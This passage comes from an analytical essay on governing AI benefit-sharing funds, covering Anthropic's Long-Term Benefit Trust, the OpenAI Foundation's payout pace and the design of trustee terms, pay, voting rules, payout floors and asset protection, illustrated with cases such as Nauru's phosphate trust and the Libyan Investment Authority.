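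Even so, the Danish boards overlap far less than OpenAI's, and most of the foundation's directors don't sit on the company's board. The dispute also suggests that separate trustees with enough votes can replace a company's board when they are unhappy with it. They may still have used that power badly, since an independent board can make mistakes as easily as a captured one.

### Trustees who elect the people in charge

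Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives out no money, but a benefit-sharing fund could borrow its design, which separates choosing an organization's leaders from running it. The trust holds one special Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees own no Anthropic stock, take no share of its profits and are paid only for their time. In a fund built this way, a small group of electors would choose the people who make the grants but take no part in grant decisions, so applicants would have little reason to court the electors.

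Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with the company. Of the original five, only Neil Buddy Shah, who leads a global health organisation, remains. He chairs the trust, and the other members are Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and former judge, and Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Christiano was also one of the original five and has now served as a guardian at both companies, which suggests that few people understand AI and have no financial stake in it.

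The trust gained power in stages. Its appointees became a majority of Anthropic's seven directors in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic had promised in 2023 that the trust's appointees would be a majority within four years.

One objection is that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may have much less power than it appears to. Anthropic's 2023 announcement describes "failsafe" provisions that allow stockholders with a large enough supermajority to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. Until November 2025, one of the two ways to make such a change required 75% of the voting power, excluding some classes of shares, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026).

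The size of the supermajority matters less than who holds the votes. If a 75% rule applied today and counted the founders' 50.1% of the votes in the usual way, nobody could change the trust without the founders, and they would need only about half of the remaining votes to change it. The rule's protection against investors would then depend mostly on the seven founders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises a related concern about enforcement. The public can't enforce the trust agreement, but the company and some long-standing groups of stockholders can, according to the trust's lawyers quoted there.

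The trust also can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, as a company spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in 2023, but it can elect directors who might. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

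Lévesque (2026) takes the doubt further in *Public Good or Private Gain?* She compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose legal structures are very different, and concludes that all three settle conflicts in favour of financial interest because they need so much capital. Kolter gave some evidence against this in May, when he testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model and that nobody had resisted. Two delays don't refute Lévesque's argument, but they make it hard to defend the claim that it holds for all three companies.

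Guardians who do use their power can also harm the mission they are protecting. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. The staff, many of whom held valuable equity, revolted along with the investors, and he was back in five days. Two of the three directors who had voted him out and lost the struggle resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, and the board that followed was friendlier to business. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they ended up with less influence than if they had done nothing.

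Anthropic's top lawyer at the time, Brian Israel, assured worried clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom Anthropic had consulted about the trust, told TheWrap that it could. Her answer looks stronger now, because the trust elected one of five directors in 2023 and elects most of them today. Electors of a benefit-sharing fund would run a smaller risk, since replacing the people who make grants wouldn't lead thousands of engineers to leave for a rival. But if all the fund's wealth is in one company, a public fight with that company could still cost the beneficiaries billions.

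### Number and length of terms

Small boards decide faster, and each member feels responsible, but larger boards can hold more kinds of expertise and are harder to capture. Five to nine members is a sensible range for most funds. An odd number helps avoid ties, but only while every seat is full. Anthropic's trust has four members instead of the planned five, so it could split two to two.

One-year terms make it easy to drop a trustee who does no work or, if trustees elect each other, one who asks awkward questions. Members of the Federal Reserve's board have staggered terms of 14 years, partly so that no president can quickly replace most of them. Fourteen years is too long for a field that changes as fast as AI. A single term of six or seven years would let trustees act without worrying about reappointment, and staggering the terms would keep the fund from losing all its experienced trustees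 at once.

### Pay

Many American foundations do not pay their trustees. This keeps out people who want the job for the money, but it favours the rich and the retired, and it is hard to demand long hours from volunteers. A fixed fee opens the job to people who may be unable to afford unpaid work, such as nurses and union officials.

Pay tied to the size of the fund is much worse. At the Bishop Estate, the five trustees together took about 0.05% of its assets each year, on the highest estimate of its value. The same share of the OpenAI Foundation's roughly $167 billion would be about $84 million, or $7.6 million for each of its eleven directors. Tying pay to the fund's size would also give them a reason to keep the money in the fund. Paying trustees in the company's shares is no better, because they would lose personally if the fund sold a large block and the price fell. A bonus for money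 paid out would encourage them to spend too quickly. A charter can avoid these problems by setting a flat fee, published every year, that only someone outside the board can raise.

### Majority, supermajority or unanimity

The investor Warren Buffett announced in 2024 that a charitable trust run by his three children would give away almost all of his remaining fortune after his death. The children must agree unanimously on what it does. One advantage he saw was that any of them could turn away a persistent applicant by saying that a sibling would never consent. He also named three successors in case the children died before finishing the work.

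A rough calculation shows how often a unanimity rule would block good proposals. Suppose each trustee, judging independently, supports nine out of ten good proposals and three out of ten bad ones.

| Votes needed | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 97% | 22% |
| 3 of 3 | 73% | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.2% |

With three trustees, moving from a majority to unanimity stops most of the bad proposals but also rejects about a quarter of the good ones. Requiring four votes out of five stops nearly as many bad proposals as requiring three out of three, and rejects far fewer good ones. These figures overstate the benefit of a large board, because real trustees talk to each other and share blind spots, and a board that always follows its chair judges no better than the chair would alone.

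The calculation also leaves out bargaining. A trustee with a veto can hold up a vaccine programme until the others fund her old university. Buffett had good reason to expect restraint from his children, who have known each other all their lives and have long experience of running foundations, but a founder can't expect it from strangers. On an AI fund where the company appoints one trustee, a unanimity rule would let the company block any payment it disliked.

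A fund can set different voting rules for different decisions. A simple majority is enough for ordinary grants, because one bad grant does limited harm. A deal with the founder or a change to the fund's rules might require the approval of four out of five trustees. If the trustees can't agree on any payments in a given year, the fund can make a default distribution.

### Conflicts of interest

Trustees who are formally independent of the founder may still have other business with it. OpenAI Report Card lists several examples from OpenAI, including a $20 billion contract the company signed with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held personal stakes. Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Not For Private Gain points out that both bank chief executives who joined in July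 run companies that are OpenAI customers.

None of this proves that a director put private interests first, and a tie to a bank that buys software is a much milder conflict than a personal stake in a supplier. But OpenAI has not published the details of its policy on conflicts, so outsiders can't tell which directors, if any, recused themselves when the board discussed Cerebras.

The usual remedy is for the trustee to disclose the interest and take no part in the decision. Christiano is doing this in his other role, advising the US government on AI, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models. Recusal works when one trustee in seven has a conflict, but when most do, the charter needs to keep such people off the board. It could bar anyone who holds more than a small amount of the founder's stock, or whose employer earns a significant part of its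 revenue from the founder, and apply the same restrictions for two years after a trustee leaves. The fund should publish a register of trustees' interests so that journalists and rival applicants can check it for omissions.

### Vacancies

Boards often leave seats empty because the remaining members find it convenient or can't agree on a name. Christiano's appointment suggests that a deadline helps, even if trustees take nearly all the time allowed. A charter might give the usual appointer 90 days and then pass the choice to someone else, such as a court or the head of a named university. It should also cover the unlikely case in which every trustee resigns at once, because a board that elects its own members would have no one left to elect new ones.

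### Removal

A founder that can dismiss trustees at will controls them, regardless of the charter's provisions on independence. Anthropic probably has this power at its Public Benefit Fund. Trustees are much safer from the founder if only a court can remove them, and only for serious misconduct, but removal can then be slow. The Bishop Estate's pupils had to wait almost two years for trustees to be removed.

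A charter can shorten the wait by separating suspension from removal. An enforcer could suspend a trustee at once for a listed reason, such as hiding a financial interest or missing half of the year's meetings. A court or arbitrator must then confirm the removal within a few months or reinstate her. The list should not include poor judgment, because an enforcer who disliked a grant could use that reason to suspend the trustees who made it.

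Someone also has to run the fund in the meantime. In Hawaii, the probate court had earlier appointed five special trustees to deal with the tax authorities because the regular trustees had too much at stake personally. When the judges removed the old board in May 1999, these five became interim trustees, and the schools stayed open. An AI fund could keep a similar group on standby, with no pay or power until a court or the enforcer calls on them.

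## Setting how much is paid out and preventing underspending

Even well-chosen trustees with clear powers can underspend, which means holding on to money that would do beneficiaries more good if the trustees paid it out now. A low payout rate doesn't prove underspending, because a fund may have good reason to pay only 1% a year while it builds a system for sending cash to laid-off workers. A reasonable check is whether the trustees can name what they are waiting for and what would end the wait. An answer such as "the payment system opens in March" is specific enough, unlike "better opportunities".

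Some trustees hold back because no law or charter makes them pay anything. Others want to pay but lack the staff to review proposals and check on recipients. Trustees may also fear mistakes, since newspapers report a stolen grant but not a clinic that a fund never built. If the fund's wealth is in the founder's shares, paying out usually means selling them, and trustees with ties to the founder may not want to lower the share price. Some trustees also believe that the money will do more good later. The remedy has to fit the cause. For example, a legal minimum forces trustees who could otherwise pay nothing to pay something, but it doesn't provide the staff that other funds lack.

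### The OpenAI Foundation's first year

The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its $41 million in grants that year were roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held in December, but it had held its present stake for only nine weeks. The grants were nearly three times the amount it had at the start of the year.

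The foundation also had almost no existing operation to expand. The nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit business, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 the nonprofit gave away $7.6 million, and OpenAI's tax return for that year lists only about $62,000 of programme spending beyond those grants.

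A better test began on March 24, 2026, when Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, promised at least $1 billion "over the next year". The deadline is therefore in March 2027, not at the end of December. The $1 billion includes early spending towards an older commitment, with no deadline, to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and AI resilience. The foundation would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion at $1 billion a year, but about three years if it spent 5% of $167 billion each year.

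So far the foundation seems to be keeping its promise. It approved $1 billion in grants in about eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news item from December 4. This year it announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets (described in Mahajan and Trefethen 2026, *Public Data for Health*) and an initial $250 million to help workers and economies adapt to AI. A charter has to specify whether grants count when they are approved or when they are paid. Even the full $1 billion is only about 0.6% of what the foundation held at the end of 2025.

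Staffing explains part of the slow start. According to Not For Private Gain, the foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive in September. An undated job advertisement, OpenAI Foundation's *Head of Grant Operations*, is for someone to build its grantmaking operation. Grant size also matters. The 163 nonprofits in this year's community round will receive an average of about $307,000, and at that size the foundation would have to make about 27,000 grants a year to pay out 5% of its assets.

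The foundation argued for urgency when it announced the $250 million in May, saying that "the window to get this right is shorter than we're used to", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*. It also plans to run some programmes itself, which usually takes more staff than making grants.

Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, cautioned in March that tax forms don't show much of what matters about OpenAI, including whether its products serve humanity. He is right about the mission as a whole, but useful products don't make the foundation's grants any less valuable, so they don't justify the foundation keeping the money.

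### Why the 5% rule does not apply

American tax law treats every 501(c)(3) charity as a private foundation unless it shows it belongs to another category. The nonprofit law scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity despite its new name. A charity commonly qualifies by showing that enough of its support over five years came from the general public. That test ignores the size of the charity's assets and any profit from selling investments, so a charity can become very rich through a company it started and remain a public charity.

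Private-foundation status would require the OpenAI Foundation to distribute 5% of its assets a year, or about $8.35 billion based on its assets at the end of 2025. Reasonable running costs would count towards the 5%. The foundation would have until the end of the following year to pay, and the government would tax any shortfall at 30%, then at 100% if the foundation still didn't pay. New foundations that set money aside for specific projects can pay less during four start-up years: 20%, 40%, 60% and then 80% of the normal amount. For the OpenAI Foundation, that would mean about $1.7 billion in the first of those years, still well above its pledge.

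The change would also threaten the OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI. The tax rules limit a private foundation to 20% of a company's voting stock, normally measured by the power to elect directors, and the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI's directors. It would therefore probably have to give up most of this control within several years, although many of its critics want it to keep that control. It would also face stricter limits on dealings with insiders and a 1.39% tax on investment income.

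Critics who want faster giving would do better to ask for a minimum payout in the foundation's own rules, because a founder can write the 5% requirement into any charter without also adopting the limit on voting stock.

### What 5% does to a growing fund

Suppose a fund worth A pays out a share p at the start of the year, and what remains grows by g. At the end of the year the fund is worth A × (1 − p) × (1 + g). It keeps its size if (1 − p) × (1 + g) = 1, which gives:

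p = g / (1 + g)

If the fund grows by 5% a year, it can pay out 4.8% and stay the same size, so the American rule roughly preserves an ordinary endowment, ignoring inflation. At 30% growth, it would have to pay out 23.1% to stop growing. The table starts with $167 billion.

| Yearly growth | Payout that keeps the fund the same size | First payment at that rate | Fund after five years if it pays 5% |
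|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | None | None | $42 billion |
| 0% | 0% | $0 | $129 billion |
| 5% | 4.8% | $8.0 billion | $165 billion |
| 10% | 9.1% | $15.2 billion | $208 billion |
| 30% | 23.1% | $38.5 billion | $480 billion |

Growth of 30% is plausible for an AI company. Not For Private Gain put the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If that covers the same holdings as the $167 billion in the tax filing, the stake grew at an annual rate of about 27%. But trustees can't assume such growth will continue. If investors generally expected the shares to be worth 30% more next year, they would bid up the price today.

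### The dispute over how fast OpenAI should give

The day after Taylor's announcement, David Manheim (2026), in *$1 billion is not enough*, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the foundation should spend tens of billions of dollars a year. He considers three futures. If OpenAI keeps growing through steady improvements, the foundation's shares will gain more value each year than a 5% payout distributes, so it will accumulate money. If OpenAI builds AI that transforms the world, everyone will be so much richer that grants will matter less, so the foundation should plan to spend everything within a decade. If the AI boom collapses, the foundation should have sold its shares while they were expensive.

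The possibility of a crash is a good reason to sell shares but a weaker reason to spend the proceeds, because the foundation could put the cash into government bonds and wait. Manheim also assumes that, in the second future, the new wealth reaches people without the foundation's help, but benefit-sharing funds exist largely because it might not. A translator in Madrid, for example, could need the money most in the years when AI companies are richest.

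In the comments below the post, Michael Townsend objected to the argument from growth, asking why the foundation should give now if its shares are going to soar. He said many grantees would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today. He added that the foundation might be holding "humanity's endowment", and that spending it before it has grown could be very costly.

Manheim replied that the cost would be modest. A hundredfold rise in six years would turn $150 billion into $15 trillion, and he put the share that the foundation would lose by giving away $20 billion a year at about 13%. That is too low if the money leaves at the start of each year. The shares would have to grow by a factor of 2.154 a year, so the six payments would otherwise have become:

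$20 billion × (2.154 + 2.154² + … + 2.154⁶) ≈ $3.7 trillion

This is about a quarter of the $15 trillion. If the payments leave at the end of each year, the loss is about 11%. So Townsend is right that early giving would be expensive in this future. Manheim's better reply is that a foundation that struggles to spend $20 billion well will find it far harder to spend $15 trillion well. Townsend's choice also leaves out risk, because the foundation can't promise anyone $10,000 in six years. It can only offer a stake in a company that might be worth much more or much less.

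Tobias Häberli defended a slower start for practical reasons. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker, directed just over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and 2025 was its first year above $1 billion. So he didn't think $1 billion was conservative for a new foundation, and he wanted it to commit publicly to about 5% of its assets by 2028. Manheim answered that 2026 was already the foundation's second year and that it could give through other organisations while it hired. Manheim conceded that spending the $25 billion within two years would satisfy him.

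They also disagreed about what the foundation's directors expect from AI. According to Not For Private Gain, Sam Altman has said he expects that by the end of this year OpenAI will have an internal system he would call artificial general intelligence. Waiting until 2028 to reach 5% is hard to reconcile with that forecast. But Häberli pointed out that less is known about the other directors' views, and a board that expects slower change can more easily defend a slower plan.

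Much of the dispute disappears if the foundation separates selling from spending. It could sell shares soon to guard against a crash, pay out a growing part of the proceeds as it hires staff, and invest the rest elsewhere. The foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI, so paying out 5% of that stake each year would mean selling only about 1.3% of the company. Selling shares should become easier if OpenAI goes public. Inside Philanthropy reports that the company filed confidentially for a listing in June but has not settled the timing.

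### When waiting does more good

The general case for patience doesn't depend on AI shares soaring. Suppose a fund's investments return r a year above inflation, the cost of doing the same amount of good rises by c, and there is a chance h each year that theft, politics or bad management destroys the money. Waiting a year multiplies the good that a dollar can be expected to do by:

(1 + r) × (1 − h) / (1 + c)

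If a fund earns 5% a year, costs rise by 2% a year and the annual risk of loss is 1%, a dollar does about 1.9% more good for each year the trustees wait, or 46% more after 20 years. If the annual risk of loss is 4%, the same dollar does about 21% less good after 20 years. Trustees can't estimate that risk to within three percentage points, so the calculation rarely settles whether they should wait. It also leaves out what recipients would gain from getting the money sooner. A farmer who buys a cow with a cash grant earns a return too, and a child who dies of malaria in the meantime can't benefit from the fund's growth.

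In one of the fullest arguments for patience, the economist Philip Trammell says that most donors and governments prefer to help people soon, so a patient donor can do more by investing while others meet today's needs. This makes sense for a small donor in a crowded field, but it is less convincing for a fund meant to help workers through a disruption that may last ten or fifteen years, because money saved past the end of the disruption would come too late to help them.

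When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, mostly to lend to young tradesmen, and required the last of the money to be paid out after 200 years. By 1990, Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to about $2 million, and people could spend the money because Franklin had set a deadline.

### The National Fund

Gaspard Farrer, a British banker, set a target instead. In 1928 he anonymously gave £500,000 to start the National Fund, which was to keep growing until it could pay off Britain's entire national debt. Parliament had exempted funds of this kind from the usual limits on saving up income. The trustees invested the money and other people added to it, but the government kept borrowing. By 2022 the fund held about £600 million, enough to pay off 0.026% of a debt of about £2.3 trillion.

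The trustees had done what the charter required, so the underspending was a result of the fund's design. The attorney general asked the High Court to release the money, and in 2020 Mr Justice Zacaroli held that the fund was a valid charity whose purpose the court could change under the cy-près doctrine. The trustee wanted to make grants to other charities, but in January 2022 the judge ruled that the money should go towards reducing the national debt because this was closest to Farrer's intention. At the time, £600 million would have covered about three days of the government's interest payments.

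An AI fund could easily repeat Farrer's mistake. A charter might tell trustees to save until artificial general intelligence arrives, or until a company's profits reach 1% of world output. The event may never happen, or people may argue for years about whether it has. A founder who wants the fund to wait for an event should add a date, so that the money becomes available when the event occurs or in, say, 2035, whichever comes first.

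### How fast a grantmaker can grow

Coefficient Giving's record suggests that careful grantmaking grows slowly, but Coefficient had much less money to give than the OpenAI Foundation has, so its growth may have been limited more by its donors than by how fast careful grantmaking can grow. The Gates Foundation grew faster when a donor required it. In 2006 Warren Buffett began giving it shares on the condition that it spend each year's gift in full, on top of 5% of its other assets, and allowed it two years to prepare. Its grants rose from about $1.6 billion in 2006 to about $2.8 billion in 2008. It now spends about $9 billion a year and has more than 2,000 employees, so an OpenAI Foundation that worked the same way would need a similar number of employees to pay out 5% of its assets a year.

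MacKenzie Scott, a novelist who received a large block of Amazon shares in her divorce, gave almost $6 billion to about 500 organisations in 2020 with far fewer people. Her advisers looked for nonprofits already doing good work, and Scott let them spend the money as they liked. This is probably the strongest evidence that a new donor can give billions in a year. Her approach works for food banks and colleges, which already know how to use more money, but it works much less well for a research field with only a few dozen qualified people.

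Manheim makes a related point using GiveWell, which evaluates charities and can fund programmes that save a life for around $5,000. He suggests that after spending perhaps $1 billion, it might have to accept programmes that cost $6,000 per life. A further $1 billion would then save about 167,000 lives instead of 200,000, and that drop is a poor reason to leave the money unspent.

Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation*, a blog post offering ideas rather than firm recommendations, suggests projects that could use billions of dollars. The foundation could help start new organisations, as the venture firm Sutter Hill did when it put $3.1 billion into companies in 2021. It could also promise to buy new medicines that meet an agreed standard, or provide financial backing for insurers that cover hospitals against AI-related disasters. A shortage of talented founders and managers would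 limit the number of new organisations, according to the post. Guarantees need fewer people, but a fund may pledge billions without paying anything for years, so a charter shouldn't count a guarantee as a payout until the fund pays the money.

### Remedies and their costs

The first payments below assume a fund of $167 billion. For the closing date, they also assume 5% growth and 20 equal yearly payments.

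| Remedy | First payment | Works best against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payout floor of 5% | $8.4 billion | Trustees with no duty to pay | Forced sales in a slump |
| Ramp-up from 1% to 5% | $1.7 billion | A shortage of staff | Less for the earliest beneficiaries |
| Closing date in 2045 | $12.8 billion | A habit of always waiting | Nothing left for later needs |
| Grants through other bodies | Whatever they can use | A shortage of staff | Less control over the money |
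| Default distribution | Whatever the trustees failed to pay | Deadlock and fear of mistakes | Nobody judges where it does most good |

A payout floor is the easiest of these to check, but it is hardest to meet in a crash. If the fund's value halves, a floor of 5% of last year's value becomes 10% of what is left, and trustees may have to sell shares at low prices. Basing the floor on the fund's average value over three to five years makes payments fall more gradually, but it can leave trustees paying out a high share of a shrunken fund for longer. If the shares aren't listed on an exchange, an independent valuer must estimate their value. Trustees may also treat the minimum as the right amount, so a charter for a fast-growing fund could raise the floor from 5% to 10% whenever the fund has doubled in five years.

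How well a payout floor works depends on what counts as a payout. An American private foundation can count a gift to a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor later recommends grants, even if the money sits there for years. Trustees can also meet a floor by paying for things the founder would otherwise have paid for. Not For Private Gain raises this concern about RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, where the OpenAI Foundation was a founding partner while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute directly from their companies. A charter should count only money that reaches its final recipients and that the founder wouldn't otherwise have spent.

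Payout targets that rise gradually give a new fund time to hire, but the fund can easily miss them without drawing attention or replace them with later ones. The charter can require any shortfall to be added to the following year's minimum, although a fund that falls far behind may have to spend money faster than it can spend it well.

A closing date discourages trustees from delaying spending. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that his foundation would spend about $200 billion and close at the end of 2045, decades earlier than he had planned. A fund the size of the OpenAI Foundation, growing at 5% a year, would have to pay out about $20.6 billion a year to close after ten years. But employees start looking for other jobs as the end approaches, and grantees who rely on the fund lose its support all at once. If AI puts the most people out of work in 2040, a fund that closed in 2036 can't help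 them. The charter could let an outside enforcer extend the date once, by a fixed number of years, if need is clearly still rising.

Giving through other organizations avoids much of the delay from hiring. Manheim names GiveWell, GiveDirectly, Coefficient Giving and the Gates Foundation as possible channels. He accepts that another $10 billion a year would stretch Coefficient, but thinks it could quickly use a reasonable part of that. But the fund would have less control over the results, and a handful of evaluators would gain great influence over which causes get money. New funds also compete with these organizations for staff. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the OpenAI Foundation's life sciences work, previously oversaw more than $500 million in grants at Coefficient, so some of the foundation's new capacity came from another grantmaker.

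A default distribution takes effect if trustees still miss the deadline. Equal shares suit a fund for one state or one group of workers, but they make little sense for a worldwide fund. Five percent of $167 billion is about $1 for each person on Earth, and in many places sending it would cost more than that. Divided among the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, it would be about $12 each. A worldwide fund could instead name three or four existing programmes in its charter, fix each one's share and have an outside body update the list every few years.

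The choice of default affects how trustees behave before the deadline. If one trustee likes the default better than her colleagues' plans, she can stall until December 31 and get it. If all the trustees think the default is wasteful, they have a strong reason to agree on something better, but the beneficiaries suffer if they don't. The founder should therefore choose a default that every trustee could accept but none would prefer.

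## Protecting the assets from loss, theft and political raids

Trustees have to protect the fund's money until they pay it out. They can lose it by holding too much of one company, by making bad investments, or through theft. A government or the founder can also take it for another use. Each danger needs its own defence. Spreading the money across 5,000 companies limits the loss if one of them fails, but it does not stop a finance minister who can order the trustees to hand the money over.

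| How the fund loses its assets | Warning signs | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | One company makes up most of the fund, and trustees have no plan to sell | A schedule of sales fixed in advance |
| Bad investment | Borrowed money, products that trustees can't explain, lavish hospitality from sellers | Limits on borrowing and complex products, and independent advice |
| Theft | Payments to obscure companies, late accounts, a sudden change of auditor | A separate custodian, and an auditor whom managers can't dismiss |
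| Seizure or diversion | A budget crisis, "temporary" uses of the money, emergency laws | Capital that an ordinary vote or a founder's decision can't reach |

A custodian is a bank that holds the assets and checks that an instruction is valid before it releases anything.

### Too much of one company

Unlike the two AI company funds, sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) remain broadly diversified across industries, according to *Concentration and Convergence* (2026), a review by the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds.

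Suppose a fund holds $100 billion in one stock and the stock falls by 70%, leaving $30 billion. If the trustees had earlier moved half the money into a broad share index, and the index fell by 20% in the same crash, the fund would have $15 billion in the stock and $40 billion in the index, or $55 billion in all. To get back to $100 billion, the undiversified fund would have to grow by 233% and the diversified one by 82%. But diversifying would also limit the fund's gains in a boom. If the stock tripled while the index rose by 20%, the undiversified fund would have $300 billion and the diversified one $210 billion.

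Shares in a successful company can fall by 70%. Shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk lost about that much between mid-2024 and late 2025, while the company was still making large profits. The Packard Foundation in California held mostly Hewlett-Packard shares, and its assets shrank from about $13 billion to less than half that after the technology boom of the 1990s ended. It had to cut its grants and lay off staff.

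Dennis and colleagues argued that dividends would grow as AI caused more disruption, which is a respectable reason to keep some of the risk. But this supports owning the AI industry rather than one AI company, because a translator can lose her job to a rival's model in the same year that the fund's company goes bankrupt.

AI shares fell sharply this autumn. The Nasdaq Composite, an index full of technology companies, closed about 12% below its October record on November 5, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026), and was slightly lower on December 4. Chip makers' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). A fund that had moved half its money from chip makers into the Nasdaq would have lost roughly 18% instead of 25%, a fairly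 small benefit because both depend heavily on AI. Trustees who want real protection also need bonds and companies in other industries. Even a worldwide share index contains a lot of the same few technology giants.

### Selling a large stake

Trustees who hold shares in a newly listed company often can't sell them at once. In a lock-up, existing shareholders promise the banks that run the listing not to sell for a period, commonly 180 days. Under a 180-day lock-up, a holder of Anthropic shares would have to wait until about May 2027. Lock-ups usually forbid hedging too, so the holder can't protect against a fall in the share price.

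Once the lock-up ends, a large sale can push down the price. Traders often estimate the effect with a rule of thumb:

fall in price ≈ typical daily price movement × √(amount sold ÷ normal daily trading)

Suppose Anthropic's shares typically move by 4% a day and investors trade $5 billion of them daily. If the Public Benefit Fund quickly sold half of its $74 billion stake, it would be selling 7.4 days' worth of trading, and the price would fall by about 4% × √7.4, or 11%. This square-root rule comes from much smaller trades, so the estimate is only a rough guide. If the fund kept its sales to 5% of each day's trading, it would need 148 trading days, or about seven months.

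Investors may also suspect that a fund close to the company is selling because it has inside information. Trustees who sit on the company's board often do have it, and insider-trading law may then stop them from selling. A sales schedule adopted in advance deals with both problems. For example, a charter could require the fund to sell 5% of its original holding every quarter after the lock-up until no company makes up more than a tenth of its assets. Trustees could pause sales for one quarter if they published their reasons. They would sometimes sell just before a large rise in the share price, and the charter should protect them from blame for that.

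Shares are harder to sell when they carry control of a company. In 2002 the trustees of the Milton Hershey School tried to sell the chocolate company so that the school would depend less on it. Workers, local residents and Pennsylvania's attorney general objected, a court temporarily blocked the sale, and the trustees turned down a $12.5 billion offer. The Ford Foundation could sell its shares in the Ford Motor Company more easily because they carried no votes. It started selling in 1956 and had sold them all by 1974, while the Ford family kept control.

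A founder can make diversification easier by separating voting rights from the financial stake at the start. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors through special rights that don't depend on the size of its stake, so it could probably sell many of its shares and still control the company.

### Nauru's phosphate trust

Phosphate mining once gave the Pacific island of Nauru the second-highest income per person in the world, after Saudi Arabia. The government put part of the money into a trust for the years after the phosphate ran out. At its peak the trust was worth over A$1.7 billion, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. In *From Riches to Rags* (2004), the economist Helen Hughes estimated that at most A$30 million of the nation's shared wealth was left.

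Hughes calculated that Nauru could have had more than A$8 billion if it had invested half of its phosphate income at 7% a year. Her estimate is optimistic because it leaves only a fifth of the income for all public and private spending. But even a tenth of her figure would have been about 27 times what remained.

The Asian Development Bank's *Report and Recommendation of the President to the Board of Directors* (2016) blames the failure of Nauru's trust on poor governance, weak management, a lack of professional investment advice and secrecy. The government also borrowed heavily against the trust's assets, which let politicians spend the capital without appearing to sell it. This ended when Nauru failed to repay a loan of A$236 million and the lender began taking the mortgaged properties in 2004.

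An AI fund may also be tempted to borrow against its shares to get cash for grants without selling them. If it borrowed $20 billion against $100 billion of stock and the stock fell by 70%, it would have only $10 billion left after repaying the lender. The lender might also insist on selling the shares when they were cheapest.

Nauru opened a new trust fund in 2015 with rules that address most of these failings. Its custodian, advisers and auditor must be registered in Australia, and nobody may borrow against its assets. Contributing governments, such as Australia and New Zealand, have seats on the committee that runs it. The fund publishes its audited accounts and the committee's minutes, according to IFSWF's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025), although Taiwan's agreement with it remains secret. It had net assets of A$351 million in June 2024, according to that year's annual report.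 The hardest test of the rules will come when payments to the government start, which is not due to happen until the 2030s.

### The Libyan Investment Authority

Libya created the Libyan Investment Authority (LIA) in 2006 to invest its oil money. By late 2007 it had at least $30 billion to manage, according to the law firm RPC's case summary, *High Court dismisses Libyan Investment Authority's claim against Goldman Sachs*. The LIA then paid Goldman Sachs for a series of bets on the share prices of other companies.

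In a simplified version, the fund pays $20 for the right to any gain on a $100 share over three years. If the share reaches $150, the fund collects $50. If the share ends at $99, the fund loses the whole $20, whereas an investor who had bought the share would have lost only $1. Share prices collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis, and nine trades that had cost $1.2 billion ended up worthless, according to the Reuters report *Goldman Sachs wins $1.2 billion dispute with Libyan sovereign fund* (Milhench, 2016).

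The LIA sued Goldman Sachs, arguing that the bank had abused its trust. Goldman had offered LIA staff lavish hospitality and given an internship to a director's relative, according to Mondaq's *The Libyan Investment Authority v Goldman Sachs International*. The High Court found that this was not undue influence. Mondaq's *LIA v Goldman Sachs* reports the judge's remark that the law does not generally "save people from making improvident bargains". Trustees therefore can't count on a court to undo a bad deal.

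The LIA had no effective limits on risk and no one independent to enforce them. A charter can ban investments that could become worthless by a fixed date, or cap them at, say, 1% of the fund. It can also require a written opinion from an adviser who earns nothing from the sale, and ban gifts from anyone selling investments.

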